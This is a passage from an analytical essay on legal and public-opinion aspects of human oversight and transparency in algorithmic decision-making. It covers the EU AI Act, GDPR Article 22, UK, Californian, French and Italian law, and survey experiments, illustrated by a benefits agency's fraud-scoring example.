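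The requirements in the last three rows provide openness, and registration applies most widely. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register their high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service, and requires public authorities to register their use of such systems. An authority must not use a system it finds missing from the database. This sanction is unusually direct, and neither the British nor the Dutch algorithm register had a similar one at the start. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be user-friendly, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

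The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the entries contain. A provider gives the system's purpose and a concise description of its data and operating logic. It also uploads the instructions for use, so a journalist can read the error rates and oversight measures that the provider described to the agency. An authority adds summaries of its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. If the instructions include a warning that the model performs badly for seasonal workers and the agency's summary leaves it out, a claimants' association can ask about the omission.

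The database has large gaps. The provider of a credit-scoring system must register the product, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a test version of the database confirms that a bank using the system doesn't have to register its use. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries omit the instructions for use. People can lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country in these areas, and outsiders would have most reason to examine the systems used there.

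### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital law, postponed the classification of high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were late.

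If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lender could therefore buy such a system in 2029 and still be outside the rules. The exemption can discourage providers from fixing flaws in their models, because a fix may require them to bring the whole product into compliance. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which would apply to the benefits agency.

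The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". It now requires them to take measures to support AI literacy, but not to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, though this requirement takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do.

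The Act lets a provider conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring such providers to register. The final text keeps the requirement, on the ground that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but the provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for considering the system exempt or name the member states where it sells the system. It must still name the legal condition it relies on and keep a written assessment that national authorities can request.

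The lost summary field was more useful to the public than the label "narrow procedural task", because it would have let readers compare the provider's reasons with what the system does. The agency's provider could not use this exemption anyway, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring claimants for fraud risk is profiling.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It does not cover the duty to register under Article 49, which is in Section 5 and has formally applied since August 2026. A provider can therefore argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

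### A draft standard for oversight

Article 14 does not specify how fast an overseer must be able to act, how many files one person can oversee, or how a provider should show that a system guards against automation bias. CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has clauses on the overseer's reaction time, overload and automation bias. The draft is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector.

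The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might check a random sample of last month's suspensions, respond when suspensions suddenly double, or watch the claims as the software scores them. Oversight in the draft's sense therefore need not mean that a human approves every decision. This fits the evidence on overseers fairly well, since someone who checks 300 files properly may find more errors than someone who clicks through 1,000. However, sampling would do little for a claimant whose file is not selected.

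The draft sets separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state. It also covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits how much risk a provider can leave for the deployer to manage. This limit could prevent a common evasion, in which the provider ships a poor model and writes in the manual that staff should check every output.

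The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate one on testing for it. Green found no testing requirement in earlier oversight policies, so even a modest one would be progress. How much it achieves will depend on who takes part in the tests, because a provider's own engineers working without distractions will probably catch more errors than caseworkers at the end of a working week.

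The standard is not finished. The German standards body published CEN's draft on 7 August 2026, took comments until 7 October, and still lists the CEN document as a draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that an AI standard may skip the usual formal vote if the result of this comment stage, called the enquiry, is positive. They would then hold the comments for the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand. Skipping the vote saves months, but the standard might be published with a serious weakness that a claimants' group had spotted during the enquiry.

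The remaining steps for the oversight standard could take about as long as they did for a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management. That standard went out for enquiry in the autumn of 2025. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the EU published its reference in October. At that pace, the oversight standard would be ready in the second half of 2027, a few months at most before providers of stand-alone systems have to comply.

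Another delay in the standards would no longer move the deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, reports that the Commission had wanted to tie the deadline to the availability of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Providers who want to start earlier can use official guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but following guidance does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with an approved standard.

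### When a human counts under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

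Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The AI Act uses similar wording for overseers, and Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher in Grenoble, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations can draw on the GDPR when they plan oversight of AI.

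These criteria are sensible, but it is hard to prove that they have been met. At the benefits agency, 200 of the 1,000 suspensions are wrong, so a caseworker who lifts none of them is clearly not reviewing them. If only ten were wrong, a diligent caseworker would confirm about 99% of the suspensions, and a court could learn little from the override rate. The court would have to look at how long each review took, whether the caseworker opened the payslips, and what happened to colleagues who overrode the software. An agency that logs only the final click will struggle to show that its caseworkers reviewed the suspensions.

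In a case that reached the Court of Justice, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied a score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for more information about the score, it told her the value and described the method in general terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

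The Court rejected that division of labour on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that the automated calculation of a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every loan application from a person with a low score. The Court reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not be covered because it did not make the lending decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

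The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. It also means that a nominal reviewer, such as a bank clerk who nearly always follows the score, no longer protects the company that calculated it. The Court left open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The case also concerned a score that one company calculated for another, so if an agency both scores and decides claims itself, the outcome still depends mainly on the older test of meaningful human involvement.

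Agencies have a strong incentive to add a nominal reviewer because the review takes so little time. At ten seconds per file, a caseworker can confirm 1,000 suspensions in under three hours, whereas reading the files would take 500 hours. If nobody challenges the quick review, the agency avoids the limits in Article 22 and the right to an explanation tied to them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing. They also give the example of an EU proposal on AI liability, which the Commission later withdrew. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim human involvement without specifying what the human did.

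Wilson and colleagues would ask where people are in a process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They also want to drop the word "loop" from discussions of decision systems, which goes a little far, since the word does no harm to an organisation that can answer those questions.

The AI Act mostly avoids this incentive. A benefits score is high-risk whether or not a caseworker signs off on it, and Article 86 covers decisions a human makes based on a system's output. Adding a person therefore doesn't remove the provider's or the deployer's duties. The two laws overlap for a system like the agency's, but until December 2027 the GDPR is the main source of legal obligations.

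In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing Article 22, rewording the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a company, such as a lender, can treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change was not included in Regulation 2026/1744. It is part of a separate bill on data law, and Article 22 keeps its present wording unless Parliament and the member states agree on that bill.

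### Britain and California

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. California's privacy agency has its own rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

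| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | California: privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions without a human | Barred, with three exceptions | Mostly allowed with safeguards, but restricted if they use sensitive data such as health records | Allowed, usually with a right to opt out |
| What the human has to do | Have authority and competence, and consider all relevant data, according to regulators' guidelines | Be meaningfully involved, judged partly by how far profiling produced the decision | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
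| What the person gets otherwise | Human intervention, a say and a chance to contest, plus an explanation | Information, a say, human intervention and a chance to contest | Notice in advance, an opt-out or a human appeal, and access to information about the logic |
| Who has to comply | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies and companies | Larger businesses and some that trade in data |

The UK law puts the word "meaningful" in the statute, whereas the GDPR leaves it to guidelines. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that say which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A government could use that power either to rule out ten-second reviews or to declare them sufficient. The UK law also changes what a claimant can object to. Under the GDPR, a claimant can argue that the agency should not have automated the decision at all. In Britain, unless the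 decision used sensitive data, claimants will more often have to argue that the agency left out a safeguard. A benefit claim that mentions an illness contains sensitive data, so the old restrictions still cover many of the people with most to lose.

California's definition of human involvement is the most precise of the three, and an employer could turn it into a checklist. The employer would have to show that the recruiter knew what a candidate's score meant, looked at the application as well as the score, and could have decided otherwise. A business can also avoid having to offer an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply to government, so they wouldn't cover a Californian benefits agency.

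In all three places, a decision is no longer solely automated once a human is properly involved, so the person affected loses the rights that depend on that status. If a recruiter meets California's test, the employer does not have to give advance notice or explain the logic. The rejected candidate may have had a fairer hearing, but knows less about the decision than someone rejected by the software alone. These laws wrongly treat control by an insider as a substitute for openness towards the person affected. The reviewer has only the information in the file, and the candidate might have known that part of it was wrong.

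### Two courts that required both

French and Italian courts have dealt with public bodies that decide by algorithm, and both concluded that control and openness depend on each other.

In 2018 France's parliament passed a data protection law that allowed public bodies to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law's constitutionality before the Constitutional Council. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision because of the conditions attached to it. The public body must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, disclose the algorithm's main characteristics. The person affected must be able to appeal, and whoever hears an administrative appeal cannot rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm cannot use sensitive data.

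The Council also required the responsible body to control the algorithm and how it changes, so that the body can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

Under this ruling, an agency must control its software so that it can explain the software's decisions. If the benefits agency's provider installs an update overnight and the scores shift, the agency can no longer say with confidence why a claim scored 0.74, so in France it could not let the software decide alone. It could comply by approving each version before use and recording which version scored each claim. If the model retrained itself every night, somebody would have to check and approve the new rules every morning.

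The ruling also bars a body from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. An agency that wants to hide the main features of its fraud model would therefore need a human decision-maker. This again gives the agency an incentive to add one in name only, although French law limits what it gains by doing so. People can ask for the main rules behind a decision even if the algorithm only contributed to it, and the agency must tell them how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted those data in their case.

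The Italian cases began after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country under a 2015 school reform. Some ended up far from home in jobs they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270 of 2019. It welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematics. Like any other rule, it must be knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The administration must explain the formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can follow it. The court held that the procedure was defective simply because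 it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. It also expected the administration to keep testing, updating and improving such tools, particularly if they learn.

Judgment 8472 of the same year set out three principles: knowability, non-discrimination and non-exclusivity. Non-exclusivity requires the process to include a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated decision. The court did not accept suppliers' confidentiality as a reason to withhold how their software works. In its view, a company that supplies software for public authorities to use accepts the transparency that comes with that role. It also saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of decisions that involve discretion.

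The two Italian principles support each other at the benefits agency. A caseworker can refute a suspension only if they know what it is based on, so a bare score of 0.74 would fail the test of knowability and leave the caseworker unable to perform the role that non-exclusivity requires. A nominal reviewer who only signs a form would not satisfy the court either. The judgments leave unclear how an agency should translate a machine-learning score into a legal rule. The teachers' algorithm was supposed to apply criteria that already existed in law, but a fraud model has no such legal text to apply.

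Italy has since written the three principles into its public procurement code of 2023. Authorities that buy or develop software to automate their own contracting must make sure they have the source code, the documentation and anything else that helps them understand how it works. Their tenders must also provide for maintenance to correct errors and unwanted effects. The code covers only software for public contracting, so an Italian benefits agency could choose to apply these terms to its benefits software but would not be required to.

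## How surveys measure control and openness, and how much people value them

Researchers have used several methods to measure how many people want control and openness. They ask people how far they agree with general statements, have them judge a short scenario, or make them choose between systems with different features. The results may matter to a government that has to pay for control and openness, though a court can require both without asking how many people want them.

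### Agreeing with a statement

Shin and Park (2019), in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, used surveys to study how people's views on these topics relate to their trust in algorithm-based services. For one accountability item, respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a statement to the effect that third parties should be able to examine and review how an algorithm behaves.

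The survey item closely resembles the auditability principle in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, but it omits the detailed documentation, technical interfaces for outsiders to query the system, and terms of use permitting those queries that the principle also calls for. It also doesn't specify whether the third party is a national audit office or a newspaper, or whether anyone has to act on the findings. Two respondents can therefore agree equally strongly while picturing very different audits.

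Because the item contains the word "should", it measures what people want, not whether their own benefits agency has ever let an auditor in, which most respondents would have no way of knowing.

Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement. Someone can strongly agree that software should be auditable, easy to understand, accurate and cheap without revealing which of the four they would give up first. The participants in BritainThinks' research, for example, wanted everything published but did not expect to read it.

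### Judging a scenario

Scenarios give respondents something more specific to judge. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) surveyed 1,598 people in the US, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. The division of labour between human and computer was the same in all three scenarios a participant read. In the police scenario, officers want to find weapons by searching everybody in a small area of a city, and someone has to predict where violent assaults are likely. The table describes the four versions of that scenario and gives the average ratings across all three topics.

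| Who predicts the risk and decides | Can the officer decide otherwise? | Fairness (1 to 7) | Expected accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer alone | Yes | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| The officer, who always adds an analysis of their own to the computer's | Yes | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| The officer, who usually relies on the computer's analysis alone | Yes | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer | No | 4.64 | 4.83 |

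The best-rated version scored only 0.56 points higher than the worst, and all four scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants seem to have preferred the double analysis largely because they expected it to be more accurate. Their dislike of a computer that decides alone hardly changed when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy, so it must have another cause.

An agency should be careful about claiming the 5.20 rating, because the participants who gave it had read that the officer would "always conduct his or her own analysis", which many real overseers do not do. A benefits agency whose caseworkers confirm suspensions within seconds belongs in the third row. Even there, participants rated the procedure about as fair as one without any computer (the difference between 4.84 and 4.89 is not statistically significant). Regulators who do not count token reviews as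 human involvement are apparently stricter than these respondents.

The fourth version also changes two things at once, because nobody checks the computer's work and nobody can override it. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether people mind the missing check or the missing power to override. None of the four versions includes a way for the people being searched to object or to learn the reason. The only modification offered is an override, and nobody in the scenario can change the algorithm.

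A study from Delft looked at the person on the receiving end. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank has just rejected. The story had 24 versions, made up from four variations:

- **Explanation:** every participant saw which data the bank had requested, such as income and credit score. About half also learned how much each item had weighed and what would have led to approval.
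- **Oversight:** the system decided alone, or a bank employee reviewed the cases in which the system had low confidence.
- **Contestability:** Kim had no way to object, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different human for a completely new decision on the old information.
- **Stakes:** Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

The researchers distinguished informational fairness, which concerns what the bank tells Kim, from procedural fairness, which concerns how it decides. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for about 14%. Procedural fairness better predicted how fair people found the decision overall. Oversight had no detectable effect. The safeguards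 mattered about as much for the holiday as for the house.

An appeal improved some parts of procedural fairness much more than others. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human. So people still thought Kim had little say, even with an appeal to a new human. The scenario did not mention how long an appeal takes or how often one succeeds, and either detail might have changed the ratings.

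### How a choice puts a price on a feature

Scenarios still let respondents approve of everything, whereas a choice experiment, also called conjoint analysis, makes them give something up. Researchers describe systems as bundles of features, vary the features, and ask respondents to pick a bundle. From many picks, they calculate how much each feature adds to a system's appeal, or utility. Market researchers developed the method because people are often poor at reporting what they value in a product.

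Suppose the benefits agency shows people pairs of systems for detecting fraud. When both systems find the same share of fraudulent claims but only one sends claimants a plain explanation, 60% of people pick the one that explains. When neither explains and one finds 5 percentage points more of the fraud, 62% pick the more effective one. A standard model equates the difference in utility between two options with the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other:

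utility of an explanation = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

utility of 5 more points of effectiveness = ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49, or about 0.10 per point

Dividing 0.41 by 0.10 gives about 4, so people value an explanation about as much as finding another 4% of the fraud. If one system explains its decisions and finds 60% of the fraud, and another gives no explanation but finds 64%, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the second system finds 70%, about 64% of people should choose it. Real studies estimate all the features together, but the reasoning is the same.

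The result is an average, and populations with very different preferences can have the same one. Everyone might value an explanation moderately, or half might value it highly and the rest not at all. An agency that looks only at the average could remove a safeguard that a large minority values highly.

### The German experiments

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, ran two choice experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany. The samples matched the population aged 18 to 74 by gender, age and region. Each participant chose ten times between two versions of an algorithm, and could each time opt for no algorithm instead. The versions differed in effectiveness, in transparency, in whether stakeholders could comment on the algorithm or had to consent to it, and in cost (6, 12 or 18 euros per household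 per year).

The first experiment, with about 600 people, concerned software that helps the police predict burglaries. The algorithms had success rates of 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries predicted, close to what such software can do. Each extra percentage point of success rate added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. Giving the police insight into the algorithm's general logic was worth about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points. On average, people preferred the cheapest algorithm with a 10% success rate, no transparency and no stakeholder involvement to having no algorithm.

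König and colleagues recruited 2,661 people for the second experiment, which added software that predicts skin cancer. Some participants now saw much higher success rates, from 85% to 95%. Transparency was worth roughly 4 points at the low rates and more than 6 at the high ones. The results were similar for cancer and burglary.

König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but the gains can also be seen as large. Software that goes from predicting 5% of burglaries to 9.5% nearly doubles its successes, and software that goes from detecting 85% of cancers to 91% misses 9 in 100 instead of 15. People who want that much in return for giving up transparency arguably value it quite highly.

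A bigger difficulty is how the experiments defined transparency. At the lowest level, only the software company knew how the algorithm worked. At the middle level, the organisation using it understood its general logic, and at the highest, independent experts tested it thoroughly. These levels differ in who can audit the algorithm. A resident would not learn at any level why the police keep patrolling their street. So the experiments measured how much people value audit, but often not how much they value openness. When the police used the algorithm, participants also valued expert testing no more than basic insight into its logic, so they may not have distinguished a rigorous audit from a superficial one.

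Participants also saw no figures for false alarms, so they had only a partial description of effectiveness. False alarms matter because software that marked every street as dangerous would predict every burglary. König and colleagues left them out deliberately to keep the choices simple. Newer designs include more information about performance. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)*, had 9,000 people choose between decision-makers for bail and bank loans. The decision-makers could be human or algorithmic and varied on three performance measures. *FCA Public*, the registered plan for another choice experiment, sets the cases a system detects against the needless investigations it causes. The experiment would also estimate how much people differ in what they value.

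### Safeguards in a person's own case

People seem to care more about safeguards that apply to individuals. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 US adults to each rate whether five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme were acceptable, fair and efficient. The researchers varied nine features of the proposals at random, so they could measure the effect of a feature such as a hearing by comparing proposals with and without it.

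Participants found a proposal more acceptable if it gave people notice, an explanation and an option to be heard, and if it involved a human in the decision. Notice and explanation are forms of openness, while a hearing and human involvement can change the result. Accuracy mattered most to participants' judgments of efficiency, and the policy area mattered most to their judgments of fairness and acceptability.

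This does not flatly contradict the German results, because the studies asked different questions. König and colleagues asked people which algorithm they would rather have, while Haim and Yogev asked separately about acceptability, fairness and efficiency. Someone who wants effective software may well show it when choosing an algorithm but hardly at all when asked about fairness. The German experiments also did not offer a hearing or an explanation as an option, and a burglary forecast has no single applicant to whom the police could explain it.

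Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) distinguishes accessibility, which means that people can inspect the algorithm itself, from explainability, which means that they can learn the reasons for its output. Its two scenarios were a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has a lot. Explainability had the stronger effect on trust, and some of the effect carried over to trust in the human decision-maker. By this measure, access to the BOSCO source code, which Civio won, would do less for public trust than a refusal letter that explains the decision well. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, and people can trust an explanation they have not understood.

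People also like some control over software they use themselves. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova saw the same preference in Zurich.

That finding is useful to anyone who wants caseworkers to accept new software, but it's also a little worrying. If the benefits agency let caseworkers move each score by up to 0.02, they might cooperate more willingly, while nearly all of the 1,000 suspensions would stand. A measure of how much control people feel they have would rise, though what they can do would barely change. The finding also concerns people who operate an algorithm, whereas claimants can't adjust their scores.

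Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments, in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. The decision-makers offered different amounts of control and different benefits. Control and benefits both affected people's choices, but people weighed them differently depending on the context. The researchers found little evidence that people dislike algorithms by default. They suspect that some earlier studies favoured the human by describing the human's expertise but not the algorithm's.

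### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree most about human oversight. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that it made procedures seem fairer, while the loan study found no effect. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) did find one in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers, then surveyed 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an algorithm as more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and those who saw the decision-maker as able and honest tended to find the process fairer. Neither the type of model nor whether the city used public data had a clear effect of its own on how honest the decision-maker seemed.

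Wording probably explains part of the conflict. In the loan study, a bank employee looked only at cases where the system was unsure. That is closest to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's officer who sometimes checks the computer, and this officer raised fairness by only 0.20 points over the computer alone. An effect of that size is hard to see in a small sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55, the figure Hermstrüwer and Langenbach use in their calculations, the difference between two groups of about 133 people has a standard error of

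1.55 × √(2/133) ≈ 0.19

A true difference of 0.20 would usually go undetected with that much noise. But sample size may not be the whole explanation, because a further analysis of the loan data found moderate evidence of no effect.

People may also see advantages and drawbacks in human oversight that cancel out, and a single score for it would hide them. In written comments on the loan study, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had some, and 47 noted that a process without humans could be faster. Exploratory results suggest that oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias.

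The results also vary by domain, perhaps partly because people compare the software with the official it would replace. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave lower ratings in the police scenario than in the other two, especially to human decisions. In an earlier experiment they describe, Black participants preferred automated traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members. Other research they review found that public employees considered humans fairer for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied decisions about redistributing money and, contrary to previous findings, found that most participants preferred an algorithm to a human.

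The effect of the stakes is less clear. Participants in the loan study agreed that a house loan mattered more than a holiday loan, but this did not change how much they valued explanations or appeals. In another study that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, people considered algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. In their own study, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for their own case and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers hardly differed.

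In most of these studies, people only imagined the decision. König and colleagues expect people harmed by an algorithm to care more about transparency. Procedural justice theory predicts the same, because people scrutinize a procedure more when they dislike its result. If they are right, these studies understate how much a claimant whose benefit was suspended would care about transparency.

### Whether public approval counts

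One could object that none of this is evidence of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a popular agency may still answer to nobody. Even if 80% of the public approve of the benefits agency's software, a claimant whose score of 0.74 is wrong has nobody to appeal to if the agency has no appeals process.

Approval also depends on beliefs that may be false. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected humans and computers to be about equally accurate, although statistical models usually predict better than people. In the German experiments, people who saw algorithms with success rates of 5% to 15% were no more inclined to reject them than people who saw rates of 85% to 95%. König and colleagues infer that policymakers have a lot of freedom to present a system as effective. In the holiday-rental study, exploratory results suggest that people's opinion of the rental policy influenced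 how fair they found the process, so people could rate a bad procedure as fair because they like the policy.

A further problem with letting a majority decide how much a safeguard is worth is that most people who answer a survey about benefit fraud will never have their own payments suspended. They help pay for the fraud, but the errors harm other people. König and colleagues argue for firm rules on accountability, partly because the public seems unlikely to insist on them, and do not think their results justify opaque systems.

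The reply is that legitimacy depends partly on acceptance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research in which people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to accept the authority behind it and obey the law. They add that a democratic government should be responsive to how its citizens want it to decide. Claimants who think the benefits agency's software is rigged might also stop reporting changes in their income, which would make the agency's data worse and its errors more frequent.

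That is a good reason to care what people think, but their approval cannot replace an audit or an appeal. König and colleagues distinguish three sources of legitimacy: good results, an acceptable process, and a say for those affected. An agency can be strong on the first and weak on the other two, and a general approval rating would not show it.

Surveys are more useful for accountability when they ask about particular safeguards. For example, the loan study's low ratings for Kim's say in the decision suggest that a bank should improve its appeals process, not just advertise it. The benefits agency could go further and ask the 1,000 people whose payments it suspended whether the letter gave a reason, whether they found someone to contact and whether they received an answer. Claimants know these things first-hand, and an auditor could check their answers against the agency's logs.
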